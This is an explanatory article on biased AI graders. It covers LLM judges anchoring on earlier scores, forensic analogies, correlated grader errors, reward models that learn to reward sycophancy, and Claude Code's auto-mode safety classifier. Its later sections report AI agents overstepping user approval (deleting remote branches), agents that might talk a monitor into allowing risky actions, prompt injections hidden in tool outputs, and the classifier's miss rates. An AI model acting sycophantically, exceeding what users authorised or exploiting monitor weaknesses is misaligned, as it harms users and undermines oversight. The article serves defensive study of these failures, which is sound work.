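Scores fell clearly for five judges and very slightly for two more, whose intervals only just exclude zero. The intervals reflect how much the effect varied between the 20 texts, so the large number of calls doesn't narrow them. Averaged over the judges, scores fell by about 0.3 points on summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but by only 0.05 on code reviews.

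All the earlier scores were failing, because Kapetanovic and colleagues were imitating a system in which accepted answers never return for grading. The experiment therefore can't show whether an earlier 9 out of 10, like the one in the news company's prompt, would raise a score. It also can't separate the effect of the earlier score from the effect of the attempt count that came with it.

Two closer tests of GPT-4.1 point to different explanations of the effect. On one piece of creative writing, the average score it gave fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and to 4.36 when the prompt also included an earlier score. It made almost no difference whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On one summary, however, the new score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score. The pull towards an earlier number seen in other anchoring experiments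 fits the summary result much better than the creative writing result.

### Earlier labels and attempts to resist them

The second experiment used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and these labels served as the correct answers. The system's original classifier, a small Llama model, had got 219 right and 222 wrong. Kapetanovic and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to classify the messages again.

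Without the original label, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the 222 errors (21.62%). When it was shown the wrong label, it corrected 25 (11.26%). The experimenters also supplied a randomly chosen wrong label for each of the 219 messages that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.26% to 68.49%, and 17 of its 167 correct verdicts (10.18%) changed to the supplied label.

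They also tried two additions to the prompt. One asked the judge to analyze each criterion step by step before giving a verdict. The other warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

| Test of GPT-4.1 | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for one summary, without → with an earlier score | 4.245 → 3.817 | 4.458 → 3.825 | 4.500 → 4.043 |
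| Classifier's errors corrected, without → with the wrong label | 21.62% → 11.26% | 36.94% → 22.52% | 29.73% → 22.52% |
| Accuracy on the other messages, without → with a wrong label | 76.26% → 68.49% | 68.04% → 62.56% | 74.43% → 74.43% |

Step-by-step analysis made the drop in the summary's score larger. The warning to disregard the earlier score left the drop about the same size, because it raised the average by about as much whether or not the prompt included an earlier score. With an earlier score in the prompt, the average rose from 3.817 to 4.043. A developer who tested the warning only on such prompts would have mistaken this rise for a reduction in the earlier score's influence.

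On the messages that the classifier had got right, the warning eliminated the measured loss of accuracy, although a loss of about five points is within the margin of error. Seven of 163 correct verdicts still changed to the supplied label. On the messages that the classifier had got wrong, the wrong label prevented some corrections despite the warning. These tests cover one judge, one summary and one company's messages, so they don't show when a warning is likely to help, but no warning is needed if the earlier verdict is deleted.

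### When following an earlier score is reasonable

The judges couldn't have known that the earlier scores were random, because the prompt presented them as real. A sensible person who learns that a competent colleague gave a text 2 out of 5 might look harder for faults. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite research on human raters finding that earlier scores can improve calibration when individual ratings are noisy. Their experiment shows that the judges' scores depended on the earlier ones, but not that the judges reasoned badly.

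The message experiment strengthens the objection. Without any labels, GPT-4.1 classified 215 of the 441 messages correctly, slightly fewer than the original classifier's 219. It misclassified 52 of the messages the classifier had gotten right. If it had seen the classifier's real labels, it would have made 23 fewer corrections, but it might have gotten more than 23 of those 52 messages right. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test the effect of showing correct labels, so showing the real labels could have improved overall accuracy.

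Even then, the second verdict would have been a worse check, because GPT-4.1 corrected about half as many of the first grader's errors when it saw the label.

As with a model's track record, the company can combine the two opinions afterwards. Suppose the first grader gives an answer a 2 and the second, working alone, would give it a 4. If they are equally reliable, the company can average the scores and get 3. But if the second grader sees the 2 and gives a 3 instead, the average becomes 2.5. The first grader's opinion then has three times the weight of the second's, even though the company meant to weight them equally.

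### Evidence line-ups

Blind verification hides the first examiner's answer, but the verifier still knows which print belongs to the suspect. An evidence line-up hides that too by mixing the suspect's print with prints from people known to be innocent, called fillers. An examiner who hears that the suspect confessed then can't tell which print is the suspect's, and if the examiner matches a filler, the laboratory knows at once that the match is an error.

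*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) tested this on 347 undergraduates. Each judged eight crime-scene prints, either against a single suspect's print or against a line-up of the suspect's print and three fillers. Here are the shares of their answers:

| Answer | Guilty suspect, single print | Guilty suspect, line-up | Innocent suspect, single print | Innocent suspect, line-up |
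|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Matches a filler | – | 40.8% | – | 60.1% |
| No match | 32.3% | 20.7% | 64.3% | 26.7% |

The line-up protected innocent suspects mainly by spreading the students' mistakes over more prints. It also made a match with the suspect stronger evidence of guilt. With a single print, such a match was 1.9 times as common for guilty suspects as for innocent ones (67.7 divided by 35.7). With a line-up, it was 2.9 times as common. A "no match" answer became weaker evidence of innocence: it was 2.0 times as common for innocent suspects as for guilty ones with a single print, but only 1.3 times as common with a line-up.

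Students were more overconfident with line-ups, perhaps because the task was harder. The experimenters had expected line-ups to reduce overconfidence, because students were told whenever they chose a filler. A second experiment with 105 forensic science students gave similar results.

Experienced examiners make far fewer mistakes than students, so they have less to gain from line-ups. In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, 43 examiners made fewer correct identifications and gave more inconclusive answers with line-ups. Errors were rare, but the line-ups exposed a few that the usual procedure would have missed. Finding and comparing fillers also takes time. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports that using line-ups only for verification would still reduce incorrect matches without straining a laboratory's resources.

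### Mock cases in Houston

Neither method measures how often a laboratory is wrong. Blind proficiency tests can, because the laboratory knows the answer to each mock case. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains how staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center make these cases look real.

A quality division, separate from the examiners, invents a suspect and a crime with a plausible date and a street address in Houston. It gets a real case number from the police records system and submits the evidence through the police property room. Staff volunteers put their own fingerprints into the local database under false names, so a search can find them. For drink-driving cases, the division buys blood with a known alcohol content. From 2015 to 2018 it submitted 973 samples. The laboratory completed 901, and analysts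 recognised 51 as tests.

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 cases in which examiners never matched items from different guns and never excluded a true match. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite right answer, including 74% of the comparisons between items from different guns. The laboratory accepts such answers because damaged bullets sometimes can't support a conclusion, and it had made some cases difficult on purpose. Zero false matches in 143 chances is also compatible with a true false-match rate of about 2%, or more if comparisons from the same case tend to go wrong together.

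The fingerprint tests showed that the computer search often missed the right candidate, a problem outside the examiners' control. According to CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), examiners handled 376 prints in 144 mock cases without a false match. They reported no match for 41% of the prints even though the source was in the database. For nearly all of these prints, the search had not returned the right candidate, and examiners missed only two that it did return. In an ordinary proficiency test, examiners get two prints to compare, so these search failures would not have shown up.

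Some examiners recognise the disguised tests. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) describes one who noticed that a supposedly new gun smelled too old. The laboratory gives examiners a gift card for correctly guessing that a case is a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. According to a 2025 analysis of the Houston firearms data, examiners were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they had recognised a test. Only three of the 11 examiners had recognised one, and the journal has since opened an investigation into concerns about the paper. If the finding holds, error rates from tests that examiners know about are hard to apply to casework, because examiners can avoid the risk of an error by answering "inconclusive".

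### Decoys and seeded items for AI graders

For an AI judge, the equivalent of a filler is a decoy answer whose quality the developer already knows. Suppose the company wants a verdict on a new summary of the article about the Marsh Street bridge. It can give the judge four summaries in random order and ask which ones the article fully supports:

| Summary | Correct verdict | Judge's verdict (invented) |
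|---|---|---|
| The council voted 7–2 to close the bridge until October. | Pass | Pass |
| The council voted 7–2 to close the bridge until November. | Fail | Pass |
| The council voted unanimously to close the bridge for repairs. | Fail | Fail |
| The new summary | Unknown | Pass |

The judge failed to detect the wrong month, so the company should have someone check the new summary instead of relying on the judge's pass. The judge would also find it harder to use any hint in the prompt that one summary comes from the newest model, because it couldn't match the hint to a particular summary.

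The decoys need to resemble the new summary in style and length, or the judge may be able to tell which one is new. They should include both good and bad summaries, and their known verdicts have to stay out of the prompt. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) added a reference answer marked with the top score and found that, across five judges, between 35% and 49% of scores changed. Some of those changes may have been improvements, but a judge can't be tested on decoys whose verdicts are in its prompt.

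No published trial appears to have tested such line-ups with AI judges. The human results suggest that a developer should watch for the judge becoming stricter overall. Grading four summaries together also lets each affect the verdict on the others. If the developer can delete the biasing information, grading each summary in a separate call is probably better.

Seeded items are the equivalent of Houston's mock cases, and they don't have this problem. The developer mixes answers that people have carefully graded into the ordinary workload, and the judge grades each one in a separate call. Houston's firearms section aimed for mock cases equal to about 5% of its output. At that rate, a company that grades 1,000 summaries a day would add 50 seeds, of which perhaps 25 would contain an error. If the judge wrongly passed one in ten of the flawed seeds, it would make only two or three such mistakes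 a day. After 20 days, the company would have results for 500 flawed seeds and could estimate the rate of wrongful passes to within about 2.6 percentage points.

The fingerprint results show that the developer should put the seeds into the database where real summaries arrive. There, they test the judge and also reveal whether the filter deletes part of the article or attaches the wrong one. Seeds sent straight to the judge would miss these filter errors. The developer should also count "unsure" answers separately, since a judge could otherwise avoid errors on hard seeds by declining to decide.

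The nearest published trial, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), used known answers to choose how to combine judges' votes. A program examined 100 examples with trusted labels from each of eight sets of factual claims and then picked a voting rule. It picked an ordinary majority vote every time. The trial shows that a small trusted set can guide a practical decision, though here it only confirmed the obvious choice. The examples weren't hidden in a normal workload, so the trial can't show whether seeding works better than an open test.

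### Graders that make the same mistakes

Blind verification prevents the second examiner from copying the first, but both can still make the same mistake for the same reason. The comparison between examiners and AI graders is weakest on this point.

Suppose two graders each give the wrong verdict on a proportion p of answers, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one grader's error tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always err together. The probability that both are wrong is

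P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two graders each have an error rate of 10% and their errors are uncorrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1² = 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%. The second grader therefore repeats 10% of the first grader's errors when there is no correlation and 55% when the correlation is 0.5.

A second verdict is least useful as a check when it comes from the same model as the first. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, the second call catches no errors. If its verdicts vary, the second call can catch only the errors that depend on chance.

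Different models also share many errors. Hossain and colleagues measured the correlations on pairs of answers where people had marked the better one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used judges from seven model families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. The last column applies their correlations to two graders that are each wrong 10% of the time:

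| Judges | Average error correlation | Errors the second grader would repeat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 60% |
| Three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 48% |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 29% |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 45% |
| Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 58% |
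| Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 41% |

In the message experiment, even when GPT-4.1 didn't see the original label, it gave 146 of the 222 misclassified messages the same wrong label as the Llama classifier.

More judges help less than one might expect. A standard formula converts n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.39, Kohli's nine judges amount to about 2.2 effective votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)), and adding judges could not raise this above about 2.6 (1/0.39). When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The panel did no better than its best member. *SynthAVE*'s 21 judges also amounted to only 2.6 effective votes, but that panel outperformed each of its judges, so a panel with few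 effective votes can still be useful.

People's errors are correlated too, because some cases are hard for everyone. Kohli's corresponding figures for human annotators are 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, higher than the models' but well short of full independence. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human annotators' majority answer counted as the right one.

The correlation of 0.56 between the three leading models may be misleadingly high for a similar reason. Those judges disagreed with the reference labels on only about 8% of pairs, and some of the labels may be wrong. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and the judges made independent errors on about another 4% of pairs, their errors would appear to correlate at 0.46 without the judges sharing any real mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels hardly changed the correlation among the small models, but those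 models err so often that a few bad labels would make little difference.

Choosing a second grader from another company guards against self-preference, but evidence is mixed on whether it also reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, judges from different families shared fewer errors. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as Gemini models were with each other (0.40).

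The lowest correlation they found, 0.07, was between leading models and small ones. On their figures, a leading model is wrong about 8% of the time and a small one about 34%. A small model checking a leading model would therefore catch about 55% of its errors, while another leading model, with a correlation of 0.56, would catch about 40%. But the small model would also dispute about 30 correct verdicts in every 100 answers, compared with about three for the second leading model. If a person has to settle each dispute, the extra errors caught may not be worth the work.

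To choose the second examiner, a developer can have both candidates grade the seeded items, then count how many of the first grader's errors each one catches and how many of its correct verdicts each one disputes. For claims that a program can check, such as whether a number in the summary appears in the article, the program is a better second examiner than either model because it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model.

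## Reward models and the training they drive

If the company uses a grader only to decide whether to launch a model, a biased score can make that one decision wrong. The bias can also change how the model writes its summaries if the company trains the model on the scores. Developers often train models on scores from a reward model.

### How a reward model learns

The developer collects prompts with two answers each, and people or other models label the better answer. The reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is

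P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% probability. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the probabilities.

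Irrelevant context can enter at three points:

- The labellers see it when they choose between the answers.
- The reward model reads it in the prompts during its own training.
- The reward model reads it again when it scores new answers.

The best-studied example of task-irrelevant information is the user's opinion. Suppose a user writes, "I think closing the Marsh Street bridge is a mistake. What are the arguments on each side?" A labeller may favour the answer that opens by agreeing. The reward model is given the same prompt, so it can learn to score agreement highly, whatever opinion the user states. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment.

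Deleting the user's opinion isn't always possible, because the answer may have to address it even though it has no bearing on whether the claim is true. If a user asks, "I think the bridge reopens in November, is that right?", a grader that can't see the claim can't tell whether "Yes" is correct. Some users give reasons too. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, distinguish a user who explains how a drug behaves in the body, which is evidence, from one who says "As a doctor, you should agree with me", which is only pressure.

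### What reward models learn about agreement

The main early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data by 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

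In the same study, the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with a misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but they lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The test was severe because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

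More recent work suggests that people reward agreement partly because it is often deserved. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less, in points:

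| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The most worrying figure is Chatbot Arena's 23.4 points. Its votes come from real users of an open website, whereas HH-RLHF's labels come from crowd-workers paid to choose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment's come from people recruited in five countries for research on differences in values. The way a developer collects labels may therefore matter a great deal, but the datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of collection method. Even when trained on a dataset full of valid claims, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general instead of agreement with true statements.

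Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models directly. They kept only questions on which a model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added the user's own suggestion to the prompt:

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
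| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The last column is a control. Each model had already ranked these answers correctly, so a correct suggestion should have left its accuracy at 100%. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, fell to 60.2%, which means the extra sentence disrupted its scores even when the user was right. AllenAI's model hardly ever made that kind of mistake, so its 58.3% is much clearer evidence of deference to the user.

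### How training magnifies a small bonus

Suppose two answers to the question about the bridge arguments are equally good, but one endorses the user's view. The labellers slightly prefer that one, so the reward model learns a bonus of 0.4 for agreement. By the formula, the agreeing answer should win 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%, of comparisons.

That 60% describes the labellers, but the reward model scores the agreeing answer higher every time. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring answer will therefore always keep the agreeing one, and would do so even if the other answer were 0.3 points better.

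Developers often generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N selection. If half of the model's answers agree with the user, these are the chances that the selected answer does:

| Answers to choose from | All equally good | Quality varies (standard deviation of one point) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 56% |
| 16 | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| 64 | Over 99.9% | 72% |

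Real differences in quality dilute the bonus, but they don't stop it from growing with the number of answers.

Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to make high-scoring answers more likely, has a similar effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a common version. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward answers. If agreeing and non-agreeing answers are equally good on average and vary in the same way, a reward bonus of 0.4 for agreement multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.4β). Starting from 50%, agreement rises to 60% when β is 1, 88% when β is 5 and 98% when β is 10.

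Training magnifies a reward model's bias, whether it favours agreeing with the user or correcting them. Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts containing a user's mistake, had a model produce 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

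How often labellers prefer agreement isn't enough to predict which way the reward model leans, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. The formula turns each winning percentage into a difference in scores, which becomes very large as the percentage nears 0 or 100. If the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs but only 1% of the time in the tenth, its average score advantage is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

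The growth in an actual training run was much smaller than in the constructed example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on scores from an LLM judge, using rubrics for 20 admirable qualities. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each quality, they also trained a model on a rubric that prioritised its opposite. The average gap in inappropriate agreement was 0.3 points after ten training steps, 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, and it was still growing when training stopped. The experimenters had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and qualities picked at random had effects in both directions.

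### Blinding the labellers

The most direct equivalent of the forensic remedy is to hide the user's opinion from the labellers, or at least to have someone other than the user choose between answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that independent labellers would produce a less sycophantic reward model, because people who grade answers to their own questions may reward answers for confirming their beliefs. They didn't test this, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of blinding's effect.

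Using labellers who didn't write the questions is probably not enough to stop them favouring answers that agree with the user. The crowd-workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment hadn't written the questions, but they still sometimes preferred an answer that agreed with the user's misconception, particularly when the misconception was hard to spot. Hiding the user's opinion wouldn't help if the labeller shared the mistake, and it would prevent the labeller from seeing whether the answer addressed what the user said.

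Ordinary quality checks may miss contaminated labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that labellers who work under the same conditions may all be biased in the same direction, so their agreement proves little. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators didn't notice when experimenters swapped their recorded preferences, and reward models learned from the corrupted labels with no visible change in the standard metrics. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested contamination by planting a sycophantic phrase in the training data. The standard Bradley–Terry model generally had the lowest accuracy on natural examples, particularly when contamination was heavy, while a method designed to suppress such shortcuts stayed more accurate.

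### Swapping the irrelevant feature

A developer can instead leave the labels unchanged and teach the reward model that a feature doesn't matter. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) did this for statements about the user's identity, such as gender. It made three copies of every training example with different, randomly chosen statements and kept the original label, so the statements no longer predicted which answer was preferred. This reduced the bias considerably in a reward model built on Llama 2 7B.

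*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs labelled as ties. If neither answer in a pair addresses the question, the reward model learns not to prefer one of them for its bullet points.

Swapping works well when the same answer suits both versions of the prompt, but it often doesn't when the versions state different opinions. "Yes, that's right" is correct for a user who thinks the bridge reopens in October and wrong for one who thinks November, so the developer can't copy the label from one version to the other. Even race and gender sometimes matter. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in one of those attributes. A language model used a policy they had developed with experts to classify the pairs. It classified 67% as needing the same response, 15% as needing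 different responses, for example because a health risk differed, and 18% as acceptable either way. Swapping the attribute in every prompt would teach a reward model to ignore information that some answers need.

### Penalising changes in the score

*reWordBench* (2025) builds the requirement into training. For an answer y with a target score s and a paraphrase y′ of that answer, the reward model minimises the average of

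(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises any difference between the scores given to an answer and its paraphrase. α sets the strength of this penalty. Reward models trained only on paraphrases also became more robust to other kinds of changes. However, paraphrasing the prompts instead of the answers worked less well in preliminary tests, so the method may be less effective at shielding reward models from a user's opinion, which appears in the prompt.

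Some changes in a reward model's scores don't affect training. Demir and colleagues scored identical answers under prompts that differed only in the person's race or gender, and the scores averaged about 0.24 points higher under the "white" and "male" versions. This constant shift cancels out in the training method they used, which compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt. But answers also scored an extra 0.09 points (for race) or 0.15 points (for gender) under the version of the prompt they had been written for. That bonus doesn't cancel out, so it rewards the model for treating the two groups differently. A developer testing a reward model for sycophancy should therefore check whether adding an opinion to the prompt changes the gap between the scores of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, rather than whether it raises both scores.

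Ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward model made a four-billion-parameter model more helpful but also more biased. Demir and colleagues tried several corrections, all of which slowed the growth of bias but did not prevent it. One averaged each answer's scores under both prompts, but an answer with scores of 10 and 2 still beats one with two 5s. Another swapped words such as "he" and "she" so that the reward model could compare all the answers under the same prompt, then penalised the difference between the two groups' average scores. This worked best for open-ended answers and kept most of the gain in helpfulness.

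A developer can also penalise agreement. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found a signal of sycophancy inside the reward model and subtracted it from the score, which reduced sycophancy in several open models. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the constructed example it is 0.4, the size of the bonus. But this penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer has to be able to identify those cases.

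Penalising agreement with a user's suggestion, whether or not the suggestion is correct, also discourages deserved agreement. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the agreement signal from their five reward models, but couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing some agreement with correct ones or making other sacrifices. Corrections can also overshoot. Several of the newer reward models, whose developers had tried to stop them from favouring long answers, penalised correct answers for being wordy.

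### Scoring with the opinion masked

The remaining option is to train the reward model as usual and remove the user's opinion when the model scores an answer. This has the general weaknesses of deletion and one specific to opinions, which is that the answer itself can reveal what the user thinks, as when it begins "You're right to be worried about the closure".

Two groups have used the masked prompt as a comparison instead. Mohsin and colleagues generated an answer without any pressure from the user, then rewarded the model for staying close to it when the user claimed authority. They also trained the model on opposing sets of evidence, so that it couldn't earn a high reward by ignoring the evidence and repeating itself. On a separate test in which users suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by about 16 points in all five models. In Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, so the model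 still gave in more than half the time. The training didn't help when the model had to challenge the user's framing of a question or a moral judgment. The method also rewards the model for repeating any mistakes in the unpressured answer.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had a grader compare each answer with new answers to a prompt without the user's opinion, and score how much the substance had changed. This became one of 89 separately scored items that they combined into a reward. They estimated the items' weights from the AI models' own rankings of answers, which followed a set of principles that discourages sycophancy. For one of the three models, Gemma 3 12B, the estimated weight nevertheless rewarded sycophancy. Because the item had its own weight, they could see the problem and replace the reward with a penalty. The penalty made the trained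 models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether users said they liked or disliked it. Some influence remained, partly because the grader made mistakes. This approach requires extra answers and grading calls, and it can't directly control any behaviour that the list of items leaves out.

### When the bias outlasts the grader

Once training begins, a reward model's bias is harder to correct than a forensic examiner's, because the model being trained learns it. An examiner's bias affects one case at a time, and a laboratory that discovers it can give the same prints to someone else. If the company discovers the bonus of 0.4 after training, blinding the reward model may make the new scores fair, but the model that learned from the old ones will still agree too readily with users. The company has to retrain that model or return to an earlier version.

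The learned bias can also spread to other tasks. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes, then trained models on answers selected by ordinary reward models. The trained models made more stereotyped recommendations for films as well as jobs, although the training covered only jobs. Rewards built from separately scored items passed on much less of the bias. The discrimination item recorded whether the model treated people differently but not who benefited, so it couldn't directly reward a stereotype.

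Correcting the reward model wouldn't eliminate sycophancy, because some of it has other causes. Claude 2 already showed some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 language models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while greater size and training for reasoning made models more resistant to it.

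After training, a developer can still limit what the model itself reads. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before a question and found that inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. A developer could therefore withhold stored profiles when a question doesn't need them, although the model would still read any opinion in the question.

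## Overseers that watch AI agents

An overseer judges an AI agent's actions, often before they take effect. Its errors can be hard to undo. For example, if it wrongly allows an agent to delete a folder, reversing that decision later won't restore the folder. An overseer also answers a broader question than a fingerprint examiner does, so it may need more of the case information. Whether an action is acceptable depends on what it does, whether the user authorised it and who else it affects.

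### What an overseer could read

Suppose the news company tells an agent to "clear out the old drafts" of its summaries. The agent lists the folders, chooses one called "march" and issues a command to delete it. A developer could show the overseer any of these:

| Material | Why the overseer may need it | How it may bias the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| User's requests | They show what the user authorised | A vague request can look like permission for anything related to it |
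| Agent's actions | They are what the overseer has to judge | Probably least of the five, though a short command may not show its full effect |
| Agent's explanations | They may say why the agent chose this folder | The agent presents its own choice as reasonable |
| Agent's reasoning | It may reveal a goal that the action doesn't show | The overseer may adopt the agent's view of the situation, mistakes included |
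| Results of the agent's tools | They show what the folder contains and who made it | Files and web pages can contain text by outsiders, including instructions |

Everything in this table is at least somewhat relevant to whether the deletion is safe, unlike a launch date, which is irrelevant to whether a summary is faithful. The developer therefore has to weigh what each item adds against how far it could sway the verdict, rather than sort the material by relevance alone.

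### The auto mode classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. It used to ask permission before most of these actions. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of the requests, and that people who see many of them stop paying close attention. Auto mode passes the decision to a classifier, a second language model that allows or blocks each action. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that new sessions on several plans would start in this mode from 14 August.

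Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit project files without a check, but sends riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, to the classifier. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager behaviour, where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user approved. In one example, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server.

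Before each check, a program removes the agent's messages, reasoning and tool outputs, so the classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which contain the commands. In the first stage, the classifier gives a one-word answer and is told to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again in a second stage and reasons before deciding.

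Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or that were flagged afterwards, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

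The second stage released about 95% of the ordinary actions that the first had flagged, but also about 11% of the overeager ones. The sample had only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks is more precise, but if the errors were independent, a session with 100 reviewed actions would still have about a one in three chance of at least one. Claude Code therefore gives the agent the reason for a block and lets it look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, it prompts the user.

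A miss rate of 17% may still be better than the alternative, which is often a person who clicks "approve". For the August announcement, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't protecting their own files, so they may have been less careful than usual. The classifier also has more trouble with actions that are dangerous only because the user didn't ask for them than with obviously dangerous commands like these.

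Anthropic removes the agent's own text because the agent might persuade the classifier that a risky action is safe. It removes tool outputs because they can contain prompt injections, instructions that an outsider has planted to hijack the agent. The classifier can usually judge an action without them. For example, a command that sends passwords to an unknown website is unacceptable whatever prompted it.

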